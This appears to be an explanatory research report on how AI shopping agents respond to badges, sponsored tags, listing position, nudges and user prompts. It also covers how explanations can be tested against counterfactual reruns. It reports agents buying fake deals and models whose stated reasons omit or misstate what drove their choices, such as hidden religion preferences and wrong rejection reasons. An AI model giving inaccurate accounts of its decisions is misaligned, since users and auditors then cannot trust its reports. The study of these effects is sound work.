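A cue can move two models in the same direction but by very different amounts. The poster's findings cover direction, so they don't show whether a badge attracts Claude Opus 4.5 more than it attracted Claude Sonnet 4. In ABxLab, OpenAI's models differed in their response to the inserted sentences almost as much as the full set of models did. Newer models weren't consistently harder to sway. GPT-5 responded less than GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4 responded far more than the older, smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

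The December revision reports that agents have made fewer errors over time on simple tasks with one clearly best product. Tests on the earlier models show that this improvement was uneven. In one test, the user asked for a pink mouse pad or stapler and only one listing was pink. In the others, the listings differed only in price.

| Failure rate | Wrong colour | One listing 5% cheaper | Random prices, close together | Random prices, far apart |
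|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13.5% | 36.8% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.4% | 6.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Claude became much better at spotting a single 5% discount, but all three versions failed equally often when the prices were close together. Those prices had a standard deviation of 30 cents, so the cheapest listing was about 17 cents below the next on average. Missing a difference that small is a trivial mistake, though slightly less so for toothpaste than for a washing machine.

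These tests also provide little evidence of how models respond to cues. A model can learn to find the cheapest of eight identical lamps and still favour the top row, or a badge, when the lamps differ. The December revision reports roughly this pattern, with position biases persisting while the simple errors fell.

### Trials with 2026 models

*3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* (Manic, November 2026) reports a trial in which three Claude models chose 1,980 times from the same 20 products, taken from Shopify, a company whose software runs online shops. Each model had a different favourite. Anthropic makes all three models, so a seller who prepares a listing "for Claude" is preparing it for several buyers with different preferences.

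Models with different favourites can still have similar preferences. If three products had nearly equal shares, each could lead under one model by a point or two. If each model's favourite were instead an independent random draw from the 20 products, all three would differ about 86% of the time (19/20 × 18/20). The result rules out a single product that dominates under every model, but the full set of shares matters more than which product comes first.

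In tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company, when one agent chose a product, at least one other agent also chose it 73% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026). Making the customer's needs more specific changed some of the choices.

That figure is compatible with the Shopify result, because agents can recommend overlapping sets of products and still rank them differently. It also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If four agents each picked one of five products at random, a given agent's pick would match at least one other's 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Adding agents, or letting each recommend several products, would raise this chance rate.

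Models can also differ in how careful they are, not just in which cues they prefer. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models in 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, and Claude Opus was the only model that never did. If the models had equal numbers of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate for Claude Opus, and probably for several of the others.

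### What a seller can do

A seller's total share depends on which models its customers use. If model m handles a fraction w of the searches and picks the product with probability s, the total is

$$S = \sum_m w_m s_m$$

Suppose an update cuts a lamp's share of one model's purchases by 25 percentage points, as the Gemini update did for the Fitbit Versa. If that model handles 30% of searches, the lamp's overall share falls by 7.5 points. At 5 dollars of profit per sale, the seller loses 375 dollars per 1,000 searches. If all the seller's customers used that model, the loss would be 1,250 dollars.

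Sellers can try to win back sales by rewriting the listing, and the ACES team tested how well this works. The team ran 200 trials per category to record each product's share, then picked a product that had made sales. GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, received a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales figures, and wrote a new title without inventing features. The team then repeated the 200 trials with only the title changed.

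The new title added an average of 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of model and category, but added between 9.0 and 23.6 points in the rest.

The gains also didn't carry over well from one model to another. For a desk mat by Aothia, GPT-4.1 suggested a title that described the mat as large and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front. The mat gained 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the last gain could be chance. A title tuned to one model may therefore lose its advantage after an update, but a new title costs almost nothing, so a seller can test again each time. The experiment let only one seller change its title, and if all eight did, much of the gain might disappear.

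Model updates could also change which products get badges. If a marketplace awards "Overall Pick" partly on sales, a new model version that shifts sales to another lamp may eventually move the badge there. The badge would then draw more agents to that lamp, including agents whose models had never preferred it.

### What an auditor has to repeat

An audit describes the version that the auditor tested, and its findings can expire when the developer releases another. The number of trials needed to notice a change depends mostly on its size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a move in a product's share from p₁ to p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly

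$$n \approx 7.84 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials of each version. A fall from 40% to 15% takes about 46. A rise from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250. A cheap weekly check could therefore catch a change like the Gemini update, while smaller shifts call for a much longer test.

Auditors also used to be able to make repeated runs of many models more alike by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects each word. According to Anthropic's developer guide, quoted in spintax.site's *Why AI product descriptions all sound the same* (2026), any non-default temperature causes an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models. OpenAI lists the setting as unsupported on GPT-6 Astra. With such models, auditors have to rely on more trials. This has some benefit, because a customer's agent runs with the default randomness too.

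The auditor also has to keep the task the same across versions. Wadi and Ma tested eight models in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where they could charge an agent for inspecting product details. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had a vague instruction and faced this charge. If an auditor tests an old version with free inspection and a new one with costly inspection, the new version could look worse for reasons unrelated to the update.

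The ACES team proposes public dashboards that would show each model's position biases and its response to prices, ratings and badges for each release. The dashboards wouldn't rank the models, since most shopping requests have no single right answer. They would be most useful if developers kept old versions available for a while, so that auditors could compare them with new ones on the same pages.

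### When a user's agent changes

A user sees one purchase at a time, so they can't compare how often the agent picks each product before and after an update. Someone who buys an office lamp every few years can't know that last month's version of the model would have chosen a different one. A change is easier to spot in regular purchases, but if the agent switches toilet paper brands, the reason could just as well be a change in price.

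An experiment on negotiation suggests that people don't easily notice when their agent is worse. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. Each person had a budget of 100 dollars and told Claude in an interview beforehand what they wanted to trade and how their agent should negotiate. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant's agent to either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to its *Project Deal*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Opus got better prices and that the people with Haiku didn't realise they were losing out.

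The sample was small, and bad deals are harder to recognise with second-hand goods than in an ordinary shop because there is no list price for comparison. But employees of an AI company should, if anything, be better than most people at judging an agent's work. Ordinary users would probably have to rely on the developer to tell them that an agent had changed, and the ACES team recommends that developers disclose updates that greatly affect what agents buy.

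## Whether instructions, page format and longer reasoning change the response

Users decide what to ask an agent to do, shops decide whether it gets a web page or a data feed, and developers and operators decide how long the model reasons before it answers. Researchers have tested whether any of these choices weakens the effect of cues such as sponsored tags, bestseller badges and star ratings.

### Asking the agent to ignore position

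In September 2025, Allouah and colleagues ran ACES with two variations on its standard prompt. One added the sentence "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" and an instruction to judge products only by their title, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". The other added the same text plus "The user is price sensitive."

Each cell below gives the results for the standard prompt, "ignore position", and "ignore position" with the price sentence, in that order. The percentages come from the published weights.

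| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from the top row, if all listings were identical | 78% → 74% → 65% | 75% → 73% → 65% | 66% → 60% → 45% |
| A 10% product, with the Overall Pick badge | 23.4% → 18.1% → 9.9% | 19.6% → 16.6% → 10.8% | 49.6% → 32.8% → 12.9% |
| Weight of the sponsored tag | −0.330 → −0.156 → −0.263 | −0.348 → −0.282 → −0.280 | −0.223 → −0.419 → −0.260 |
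| Weight of price (logarithm) | −1.740 → −1.762 → −5.644 | −1.586 → −1.750 → −9.243 | −1.957 → −2.035 → −6.612 |
| Weight of one star | 4.886 → 5.788 → 2.072 | 7.862 → 9.047 → 4.345 | 5.739 → 5.965 → 1.453 |
| Weight of review count (logarithm) | 0.431 → 0.583 → 0.248 | 0.756 → 0.937 → 0.535 | 0.491 → 0.636 → 0.179 |

Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. Among identical listings, GPT-4.1 would still choose the top-left corner 35% of the time, down from 37%. Allouah and colleagues report a statistically significant reduction in position bias only for Gemini. Based on their weights, Claude's preference for the top row also seems to have fallen slightly (z = 3.3).

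The instruction reduced the badge's weight in Claude's choices by 32% and the top row's by 17%, although the prompt never asked the model to discount badges. The word "perhaps" may have made tags seem optional, and naming ratings and reviews may have made the model rely on them more.

Allouah and colleagues conclude that removing position bias requires a design change. An operator could, for example, show the model the same listings several times in different orders and take the most common choice. This would multiply the cost of running the model for each purchase, but it wouldn't depend on the model following an instruction it seems unable to follow.

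### Saying that the user is price sensitive

The price sentence has a much larger effect. With the standard prompt, a 10% price cut raises the odds that an agent picks a product by about 20%. With the price sentence, the same cut raises the odds by 165% for GPT-4.1, 101% for Gemini and 81% for Claude. The price sentence also removes the badge's measurable effect on Claude and GPT-4.1 and most of its effect on Gemini.

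Some position bias remains, but it costs the user much less. With the standard prompt, a place in the top row offsets a price rise of 105% for Claude and 97% for GPT-4.1. Adding the price sentence cuts these figures to 11% and 7%, or about $2.25 and $1.40 on a $20 lamp. Gemini switches to slightly favouring the bottom row.

The price sentence also makes agents give less weight to quality. Under the standard prompt, a product that lost 0.4 stars would need a price cut of about 69% for Gemini to be as likely to choose it as before, but with the price sentence it would need a cut of only about 8%. This might not suit a user who wants to save money but also wants a lamp that lasts.

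Fewer products also sell when the prompt includes the price sentence. Judging by the regression's row counts, each model picked an average of 6.6 to 6.9 of the eight products in a category at least once under the standard prompt, and 5.6 to 5.8 with the price sentence.

### Whether stated preferences act as hard rules

In ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues tested a wider range of preferences on six models. They added a short user profile to the task, and each version was meant to make the agent respond either more or less to one attribute.

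| Attribute | Profile meant to increase its effect | Profile meant to decrease its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The user is on a tight budget | The user will pay more for a better product |
| Rating | The user values highly rated products | The user cares little what other customers think |
| Expert recommendation | The user highly values expert recommendations | The user doesn't trust expert recommendations |

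A fourth pair of profiles combined price and rating, for example a tight budget with a liking for highly rated products.

When the profile described a user who valued experts, the agents almost always chose the product with the inserted recommendation, and price and rating mattered little. When it described a user who distrusted experts, the recommendation's effect nearly disappeared and occasionally reversed. The price and rating profiles worked much the same way. Cherep and colleagues write on the project's website that such preferences "act almost like hard rules".

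That describes the ABxLab results well, but the agents may be weighing everything together, as they may be with the apparent ordering of ratings and prices. The two products in each pair had similar prices and ratings, so a strong preference would usually decide the choice whether or not the agents weighed everything together.

ACES provides some evidence against a hard rule, at least for price. If an agent always picked the lowest price, or the lowest price per unit, the conditional logit would predict nearly every choice, and its pseudo R-squared, a measure of fit that reaches 1 when the predictions are perfect, would be close to 1. With the price sentence, it rose from 0.45 to 0.60 for Claude, from 0.51 to 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.43 to 0.58 for Gemini. Ratings and reviews also still had some influence. Misread prices could explain part of the shortfall from 1, but these models seldom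 missed a cheaper product in the simpler tests.

The wording may also matter. "On a tight budget" suggests a limit on what the user can spend, whereas "price sensitive" suggests the user is willing to trade price against other things. Nobody has tested both phrases in the same shop.

### When the user states no preference

The large badge and position effects in ACES were measured with a prompt that states no preference, and many real requests are just as vague. When someone asks for "a good office lamp", the agent has to decide how much weight to give a badge, and that weight varies by model.

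Stating a preference gives the agent another basis for its choice, but a single preference can lead it to neglect other factors. A user who cares about both price and quality should probably mention both. Users should also be careful about asking for expert-recommended products, because an agent may then choose whichever seller mentions an expert. In ABxLab, the experimenters inserted those recommendations at random, so they were not evidence of the product's quality.

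### Replacing the page with data

In the headless version of ACES, a plain list of records replaces the screenshot. Badges and position still affect the agents' choices, and the badge's effect is larger. The page's appearance is therefore not the only reason they matter.

The next table gives the headless results for the same three prompts, in the same order.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
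|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the first listing, if all were identical | 30% → 35% → 21% | 27% → 24% → 15% | 16% → 18% → 13% |
| A 10% product, with the Overall Pick badge | 58.4% → 32.8% → 14.2% | 55.6% → 26.7% → 11.1% | 72.7% → 39.5% → 22.1% |
| A 10% product, with the sponsored tag | 5.4% → 5.3% → 8.1% | 1.8% → 2.1% → 6.0% | 8.9% → 8.9% → 9.2% |

If choices were spread equally across positions, the first listing would get 12.5% of them. Claude's share of choices falls fairly steadily from the top of the list to the bottom, GPT-4.1 mainly favours first place, and Gemini picks third place most often, at 22%. The Gemini figures are less precise because Allouah and colleagues ran only 100 trials per category with it, compared with 500 for the other two.

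Asking Claude to ignore position raised the first listing's share of its choices from 30% to 35%. The instruction made Claude less likely to choose the listings just below the top, and some of those choices went to the first listing instead. Allouah and colleagues describe position effects as weaker under this prompt, which is true of most individual weights but not of the first listing's share.

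The models may read data more reliably than screenshots. This could explain the larger badge effect for Claude, but it can't fully explain it for GPT-4.1 or Gemini. More reliable reading would give every attribute more influence and leave the badge's value relative to ratings unchanged. For Claude, that value changed little, from about 0.22 stars on the page to 0.26 in the feed. It rose from 0.10 to 0.21 stars for GPT-4.1 and from 0.35 to 0.56 for Gemini.

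The two versions of ACES also differ in more than format. The feed leaves out the product pictures, which may have given the models other reasons to prefer an item. With the screenshot prompt, the model explains its criteria and compares the products before it chooses, while with the feed prompt it gives the product's number first and a brief reason afterwards. Some of the badge's extra influence may therefore come from the lack of written reasoning before the choice.

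### Step-by-step prompts and reasoning models

The screenshot results show that writing out some reasoning doesn't remove the effects of badges and position. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested this more directly on older models, using a game in which a player chooses among baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden at first, and the player gives up points to reveal them one cell at a time. The experimenters added nudges, such as a preselected basket or a suggestion to consider a particular one.

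The tests covered eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to think step by step changed some of their choices, but neither that nor giving them examples of how people had played removed their sensitivity to nudges.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), a later version of the study, covers fourteen models. People chose the default basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it and 88% of the time when the game preselected it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini accepted the preselected basket every time. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't differ significantly from people.

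GPT-5's choices changed with the amount of reasoning it used. At minimal effort, it accepted the default 99% of the time, but at medium effort, it accepted the default less often than people did. It also followed an early suggestion 64% of the time at minimal effort and 60% at low effort, compared with 35% for people. The game picked the suggested basket at random, so following the suggestion gave no general advantage. Extra reasoning also made the models considerably more expensive to run.

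### Why reasoning can strengthen a cue

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) found in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that longer reasoning can also make a cue more effective. Their study draws on dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic judgement from slow deliberation. An automatic nudge, such as a preselected product that the shopper gets by doing nothing, works without deliberation. A reflective nudge, such as a message about other customers' opinions, gives the shopper information to consider.

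Halimeh and colleagues compared models with reasoning off and set to high, as stand-ins for fast and slow thinking. To check the comparison, they asked the models to count letters in words, a task that usually takes deliberate effort. Accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with high reasoning.

The main experiment used an online grocery shop modelled on an earlier study of human shoppers. Agents operated the shop through a browser and bought one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. The experiment tested two nudges separately. The shop either preselected one product in every category or labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. A control group saw neither nudge. The experiment used 3,600 agents, 600 for each of six models, which made 21,600 choices. In each nudge condition, half of the agents saw the nudge on one set of products and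 half saw it on the other set, so agents would choose the nudged products 50% of the time if the nudge had no effect.

High reasoning made agents less likely to keep a preselected product but more likely to follow a satisfaction label. Across all six models, agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% of the time with high reasoning (odds ratio 0.51). They followed the label 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with high reasoning (odds ratio 1.71).

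The next table shows each model's estimated rate of choosing the nudged product without reasoning and with high reasoning. The satisfaction figures for the two Gemini models come from the published coefficients.

| Model | Preselected product | Highest-satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% → 48% | 98% → 98% |
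| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% → 88% | 83% → 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% → 99% | 97% → over 99% |

Neither average describes every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash shows by far the largest drop for defaults, to about the 50% expected by chance. The drop is also statistically credible for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but not for the other three. Reasoning clearly strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label only in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and it slightly weakened the effect in GPT-5.4. Several models already followed the label nearly every time without reasoning, which left little room for an increase.

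Halimeh and colleagues attribute the opposite effects to how each nudge works. Reasoning weakens the default because it leads the agent to compare the products instead of accepting the one already selected. The satisfaction label has an effect only if the agent considers it, and an agent that reasons for longer may consider it more.

A simpler explanation is that reasoning helps an agent tell which information is useful. A label showing a high satisfaction score, if true, is a good reason to buy a carton of milk, whereas preselection reveals little about the milk. The shop otherwise offered only a picture and a short description, so following the label could be sensible. This explanation fits the basket game, in which more reasoning made models less likely to follow an early suggestion chosen at random, and the earlier finding that more reasoning reduces the effect of rank. But an agent that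 reasons well from the label can still be wrong if the label is false, and the experiment gave agents no way to check it.

For ACES, this suggests that reasoning would reduce position bias more than it would weaken the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, which looks like evidence of quality. The main ACES experiments can't test this because they ran with reasoning off or unavailable. The grocery experiment didn't include sponsored tags or scarcity notices.

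Halimeh and colleagues also propose that shops mark persuasive elements in machine-readable form, so that agents can recognise them and give them less weight. The headless ACES feed comes close to testing this idea, because it puts the badge and the sponsored tag in their own labelled fields. The models counted the sponsored tag against products, GPT-4.1 heavily, but they gave the badge more weight than they had on the web page.

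## What agents say when asked why they chose

Suppose an agent buys a lamp and writes that it chose the lamp for its 4.6-star rating, fair price and "Overall Pick" badge. Here the agent gives the badge as a reason. An agent can also mention a badge without giving it as a reason, for example by listing it among the lamp's features. Neither statement shows that the badge affected the choice, which depends on whether the agent would have bought the same lamp without the badge.

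A researcher can count mentions and stated reasons in what an agent wrote, but can't measure a badge's influence from the text alone. The agent may cite a badge as its reason for buying a lamp it would have bought anyway, or it may buy the lamp because of the badge and write only about the rating.

### What ABxLab's agents wrote

Cherep and colleagues analysed the thoughts and memory notes that ABxLab's agents write before each action. They used GPT-4o, one of the seventeen models in the study, to classify the text. GPT-4o first recorded whether an agent explicitly mentioned the price, the rating or number of reviews, the inserted marketing sentence, or anything else. It then chose one or more deciding factors from the same four categories and quoted the agent's words as evidence.

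Under the coding rules, the inserted sentence could count as a deciding factor only if the agent explicitly mentioned it, so the analysis can't detect influence the agent didn't mention. If the sentence swayed an agent that wrote only about price, GPT-4o would have coded price as the deciding factor.

Cherep and colleagues chart how often each model mentioned price, rating and the inserted sentence, but do not give the percentages. They report that the mentions closely match the effects they measured in the randomised trials. The ordered rule they had proposed was hard to see in the agents' notes. GPT-4o also put a high proportion of its answers under "other", which they think may mean it misread some of the text. They consider the randomised trials more reliable than the notes.

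The match between what models mention and what affects their choices is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it compares averages. A model could mention ratings often and respond strongly to them overall, yet mention them in trials where they didn't affect its choice.

The instructions also encouraged mentions by telling the agent to collect information explicitly in its memory, as if it would never see the page again. In the published example, an agent looks at a headset whose page has an inserted warning that the buyer can't return it. The agent copies the warning into its memory before opening the other product's page, so the note can't be a reason for choosing between the two. In the same step, its written thoughts list the headset's price, rating and stock status but leave out the warning, so a coder who read only the thoughts would have missed it.

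The coding has no category for the order in which the agent saw the products. GPT-4.1 Nano chose mostly by that order, but if its explanations compared ratings, the coding would record ratings as the deciding factor.

The human participants also wrote brief reasons for their choices, but Cherep and colleagues report only the choices. Researchers could code those reasons in the same way. The mention rates would not be comparable, because only the agents were told to write everything down. It would be fairer to compare the deciding factors instead.

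### The explanations in ACES

Before each purchase, the standard ACES prompt requires the agent to state its main criteria, how each product did on them, what made its choice superior and what it assumed about the user. Allouah and colleagues used these explanations to classify failures, such as missing a better-rated product, in their simpler tests. They estimated the effects of the badge, the sponsored tag and position from the agents' choices alone.

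If the team's public datasets include the explanations, an analyst could count how many of the roughly 4,000 per model mention the badge. The counts would show whether explanations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which responds to the badge most, also mention it most often. If the datasets don't include the explanations, anyone could rerun the team's public code and save them.

Researchers can't reliably estimate the badge's effect from only the trials in which the agent mentions it. An agent might mention the badge only after it has settled on the badged product for other reasons. The badged product would then win every trial with a mention, and the badge's effect would look very strong even if it had none.

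The existing ACES trials also can't show what an agent would have bought on a particular page without the badge. Each scenario resets every feature, so no two pages differ only in the badge. Finding out would require new trials.

Each piece of text a language model generates can depend only on the pieces before it. The written reasons could therefore influence the choice in the screenshot version of ACES, where they come before it, but not in the headless version, where they come after. The reasons given in the headless version might still correctly describe what caused the choice.

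### How many purchases depend on the badge

The randomised trials show how many purchases a badge causes, even without the agents' explanations. For example, if Claude Sonnet 4 picks a lamp 10% of the time without the "Overall Pick" badge, it picks the same lamp 24.3% of the time with it. Over 1,000 searches, that is 100 purchases without the badge and 243 with it. If the badge never stops the agent from buying a lamp it would otherwise have bought, then 100 of those 243 purchases would have happened anyway and the badge caused the other 143, or about 59%.

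If p₀ is the selection probability without the badge and p₁ the probability with it, the share of purchases that depend on the badge is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = (1 - p_0)\left(1 - e^{-\beta}\right)$$

where β is the badge's weight in the conditional logit. The right-hand side shows that the share falls as the product becomes more popular, because a popular product has more buyers who would have picked it anyway. The table applies the formula to the ACES weights.

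| Selection rate without the badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 55% | 84% |
| 10% | 59% | 50% | 76% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 42% |

In the headless version, where the badge has more effect, the share for a 10% product is above 80% for all three models.

The same calculation gives smaller shares for ABxLab, where the agent chooses between only two products. Without the inserted sentence, each product in a pair is selected 50% of the time on average, so the share can't exceed one half. On the original pairs, about 27% of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases of the product the sentence favoured depended on the sentence, compared with about 9% for the human participants.

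The 59% figure assumes that the badge never deters the agent. If it sometimes does, the share is higher, so 59% is a minimum. Suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 searches, the agent would have bought the lamp without the badge but avoids it with the badge, perhaps because it treats the badge as advertising. Only 80 of the original 100 purchases then remain, so 163 of the 243 purchases made with the badge, or 67%, depend on it.

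A single explanation can't show whether a purchase depended on the badge. Each of the 243 explanations describes a page with the badge, and the agent never saw the same page without it. "I chose this lamp for its rating and its Overall Pick badge" could accurately describe the agent's stated criteria in all 243 cases, even if the agent would have bought the lamp without the badge in up to 100 of them. At least 143 purchases would still depend on the badge even if none of the explanations mentioned it.

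### Why a penalty leaves no trace

A sponsored tag makes an agent less likely to choose a product. With Claude Sonnet 4, adding the tag to the lamp without the badge would cut its sales from 100 to 89 per 1,000 searches, and the 11 lost sales would go to other lamps. The agent explains each purchase by describing what it liked about the lamp it bought, so every explanation could be accurate about that lamp and never mention the tag.

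This remains true when the penalty is severe. In the headless version, the tag would cut GPT-4.1's purchases of such a lamp from 100 to 18, and a seller who read all 18 explanations would learn nothing about the 82 lost sales.

An agent's explanation can reveal the penalty only if someone asks about the products it rejected. The main ACES prompt partly covers this, because the agent is told to report how every product performed. When a shopping service shows the customer two sentences about the chosen product, the rejected products are left out.

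In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had three small open-weight models answer 40 quiz questions by choosing among candidates with short written profiles. The models explained why they had ruled out a rival in 20.8% of cases when unprompted and in 72.5% when asked directly. Their accuracy stayed at about 68%.

But many of these reasons were wrong. About 32% of the specific rejections cited a missing fact that was actually in the profile. The rate was nearly the same whether or not Rastogi had asked for the reason. The tests used small models and quiz questions, so the percentages may not apply to a large model buying lamps. Still, an agent that says it rejected a lamp for being sponsored could be wrong about the tag as well as about its own reasons. A researcher can at least check whether the lamp had the tag.

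"Which products did you rule out, and why?" is a better question than "Did the sponsored tag put you off?", which invites the agent to agree. An experimenter could also put the leading question to agents that saw no tag, and count how many blame one, to measure how often the question itself produces the reason.

### Removing the cue and choosing again

The direct way to check an explanation is to repeat the choice without the cue. For the badge, the test has four steps.

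1. The agent chooses from a page with the badge and explains its choice.
2. A coder who doesn't know the result of the later steps records whether the explanation mentions the badge, gives it as a reason, or dismisses it.
3. The agent chooses again, in a fresh session, from the same page with only the badge removed.
4. The agent also chooses again from the original page, to show how often its choice changes by chance.

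The researcher then counts how often the agent mentioned the badge when the choice changed and when it didn't. The next table uses invented mention rates for the 243 purchases in the earlier example, and assumes for now that choices never change by chance.

| | Badge mentioned | Badge not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice changed without the badge | 100 | 43 | 143 |
| Choice stayed the same | 70 | 30 | 100 |

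This agent mentions the badge in 70% of the purchases that depended on it and in 70% of those that didn't, so its explanations don't help a user tell whether the badge mattered. The chance that it did is 59% with or without a mention. If the agent had instead mentioned the badge in 130 of the 143 dependent purchases and 10 of the other 100, the chance would be 93% with a mention and 13% without one.

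The table needs both rows because the top one shows how often the agent leaves out a cue that changed its choice, and the bottom one shows how often it credits a cue that made no difference. The table should also have a version that counts only explanations giving the badge as a reason, since an agent may mention the badge only to dismiss it as irrelevant. If that agent changes its choice when the badge is removed, its explanation was wrong.

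#### Changes that happen by chance

Random variation between runs can invalidate the simple version of the test. Suppose each choice is random, with a 24.3% probability of buying the lamp on every page with the badge and 10% on every page without it. After the agent buys the lamp, removing the badge would change the choice 90% of the time, but rerunning the unchanged page would also change it 75.7% of the time. The badge accounts only for the difference of 14.3 points, and no test could identify which purchases it caused.

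At the other extreme, the page might fully determine the choice. The agent would buy the lamp on some pages because of its low price or good position, and rerunning the same page unchanged would always give the same result. A single rerun without the badge would then identify the 143 purchases exactly. Real agents presumably fall in between.

The researcher can solve this by comparing the two kinds of rerun within each column of the table. For purchases where the agent mentioned the badge, the researcher takes the share that change when the badge is removed and subtracts the share that change when the original page is rerun, then does the same for purchases without a mention. If the two results are equal, a mention doesn't indicate how strongly the badge affected the choice. A precise result for a single page would take many runs. With 20 runs in each condition, the standard error of the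 difference can be as large as 16 points, so most studies would have to pool many pages.

Chance can also make a model appear to disclose less than it does. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind outside shopping. They changed one factor at a time in job, loan and university applications, found the cases where the model's decision flipped, and checked whether its reasoning cited the factor. They counted a factor as cited if the reasoning dismissed it as irrelevant, but not if it only repeated the information. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

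The published effect, p-value and sample of 2,500 applications imply that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of these applicants and 130 against. If the 130 flipped by chance, a similar number of the 220 probably did too, so the change in religion caused about 90 flips. The model cited religion in about 44 of the flipped cases. If all 44 were among those 90, it disclosed the influence nearly half the time, but if they were spread evenly across all the flips, the rate is still 12.4%. Rerunning each application unchanged would narrow that range.

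#### Changes caused by editing the page

Even an irrelevant edit to a listing might change the agent's choice. In one of Rastogi's experiments, adding the same irrelevant sentence to an option changed the choice more often when the model had named that option as a rejected rival than when it hadn't mentioned it. A test that removes a badge therefore needs a control that deletes something unimportant from the same listing, such as a line about the colour of the box. The badge's effect is how much more often the choice changes when the badge is removed than in the control.

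Rastogi had the models always generate the most likely next word so that their choices wouldn't vary by chance. The choice never changed in 1,264 reruns of unaltered questions. This method works only with models that still allow that setting.

#### What shopping studies have done

No shopping study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published the full cross-tabulation. ABxLab may have most of the data needed for one, because it kept the agents' thoughts and notes from runs with and without each sentence. The design repeats the run without a sentence for each of the ten sentences, so every pair should have ten such runs, enough to estimate how often choices change by chance. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, so chance changes should be fairly rare, although OpenAI's reasoning models ran at 1.

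Cherep and colleagues compare mentions with effects only in aggregate. Matching them trial by trial would require little more than their existing records and more careful coding of the text. Someone should check a sample of that coding by hand. One of Rastogi's automatic rules, meant to identify the option the model had chosen, instead returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses he could check. He would have had six statistically significant results instead of four if he had not corrected the error.

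Other studies include only half of the test. *A Cue's Hidden Price* accepts only "Left" or "Right" as an answer, so it has no stated reasons to analyze. The grocery experiment by Halimeh and colleagues has a control group, and a follow-up could ask the agents that saw a nudge to explain each purchase.

*Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) tests the reasons a language model gives for recommending repeat purchases. The model cites features of a customer's history that support its recommendation, such as how regularly the customer buys an item. The researchers then hide those features from separately trained ranking models and see whether the predictions get worse. This shows whether the cited features help predict purchases, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show what drove the language model's own recommendation. An agent could cite features that do predict purchases and still have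 chosen the product because of its badge.

### Evidence from outside shopping

Research on other tasks suggests that models disclose many but not all of the influences on their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including all three from the main ACES experiments, and in the hiring task every one had at least one preference that it mostly left out of its reasoning. These hidden preferences changed the acceptance rate by only about 3 to 5 points. Of the other entries in their results, 83% were factors that the researchers set aside because the models had cited them often enough. An "Overall Pick" badge is easier to name than the ethnic association of an applicant's first name, so agents may cite it more readily, though nobody has shown that they do. Citing a factor also doesn't prove that it mattered. When Rastogi added the information that a model had said a rejected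 candidate lacked, three small models switched to that candidate more often than when he added an irrelevant sentence (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). He found no clear effect with three other models, or with the first three when they had six options instead of four.

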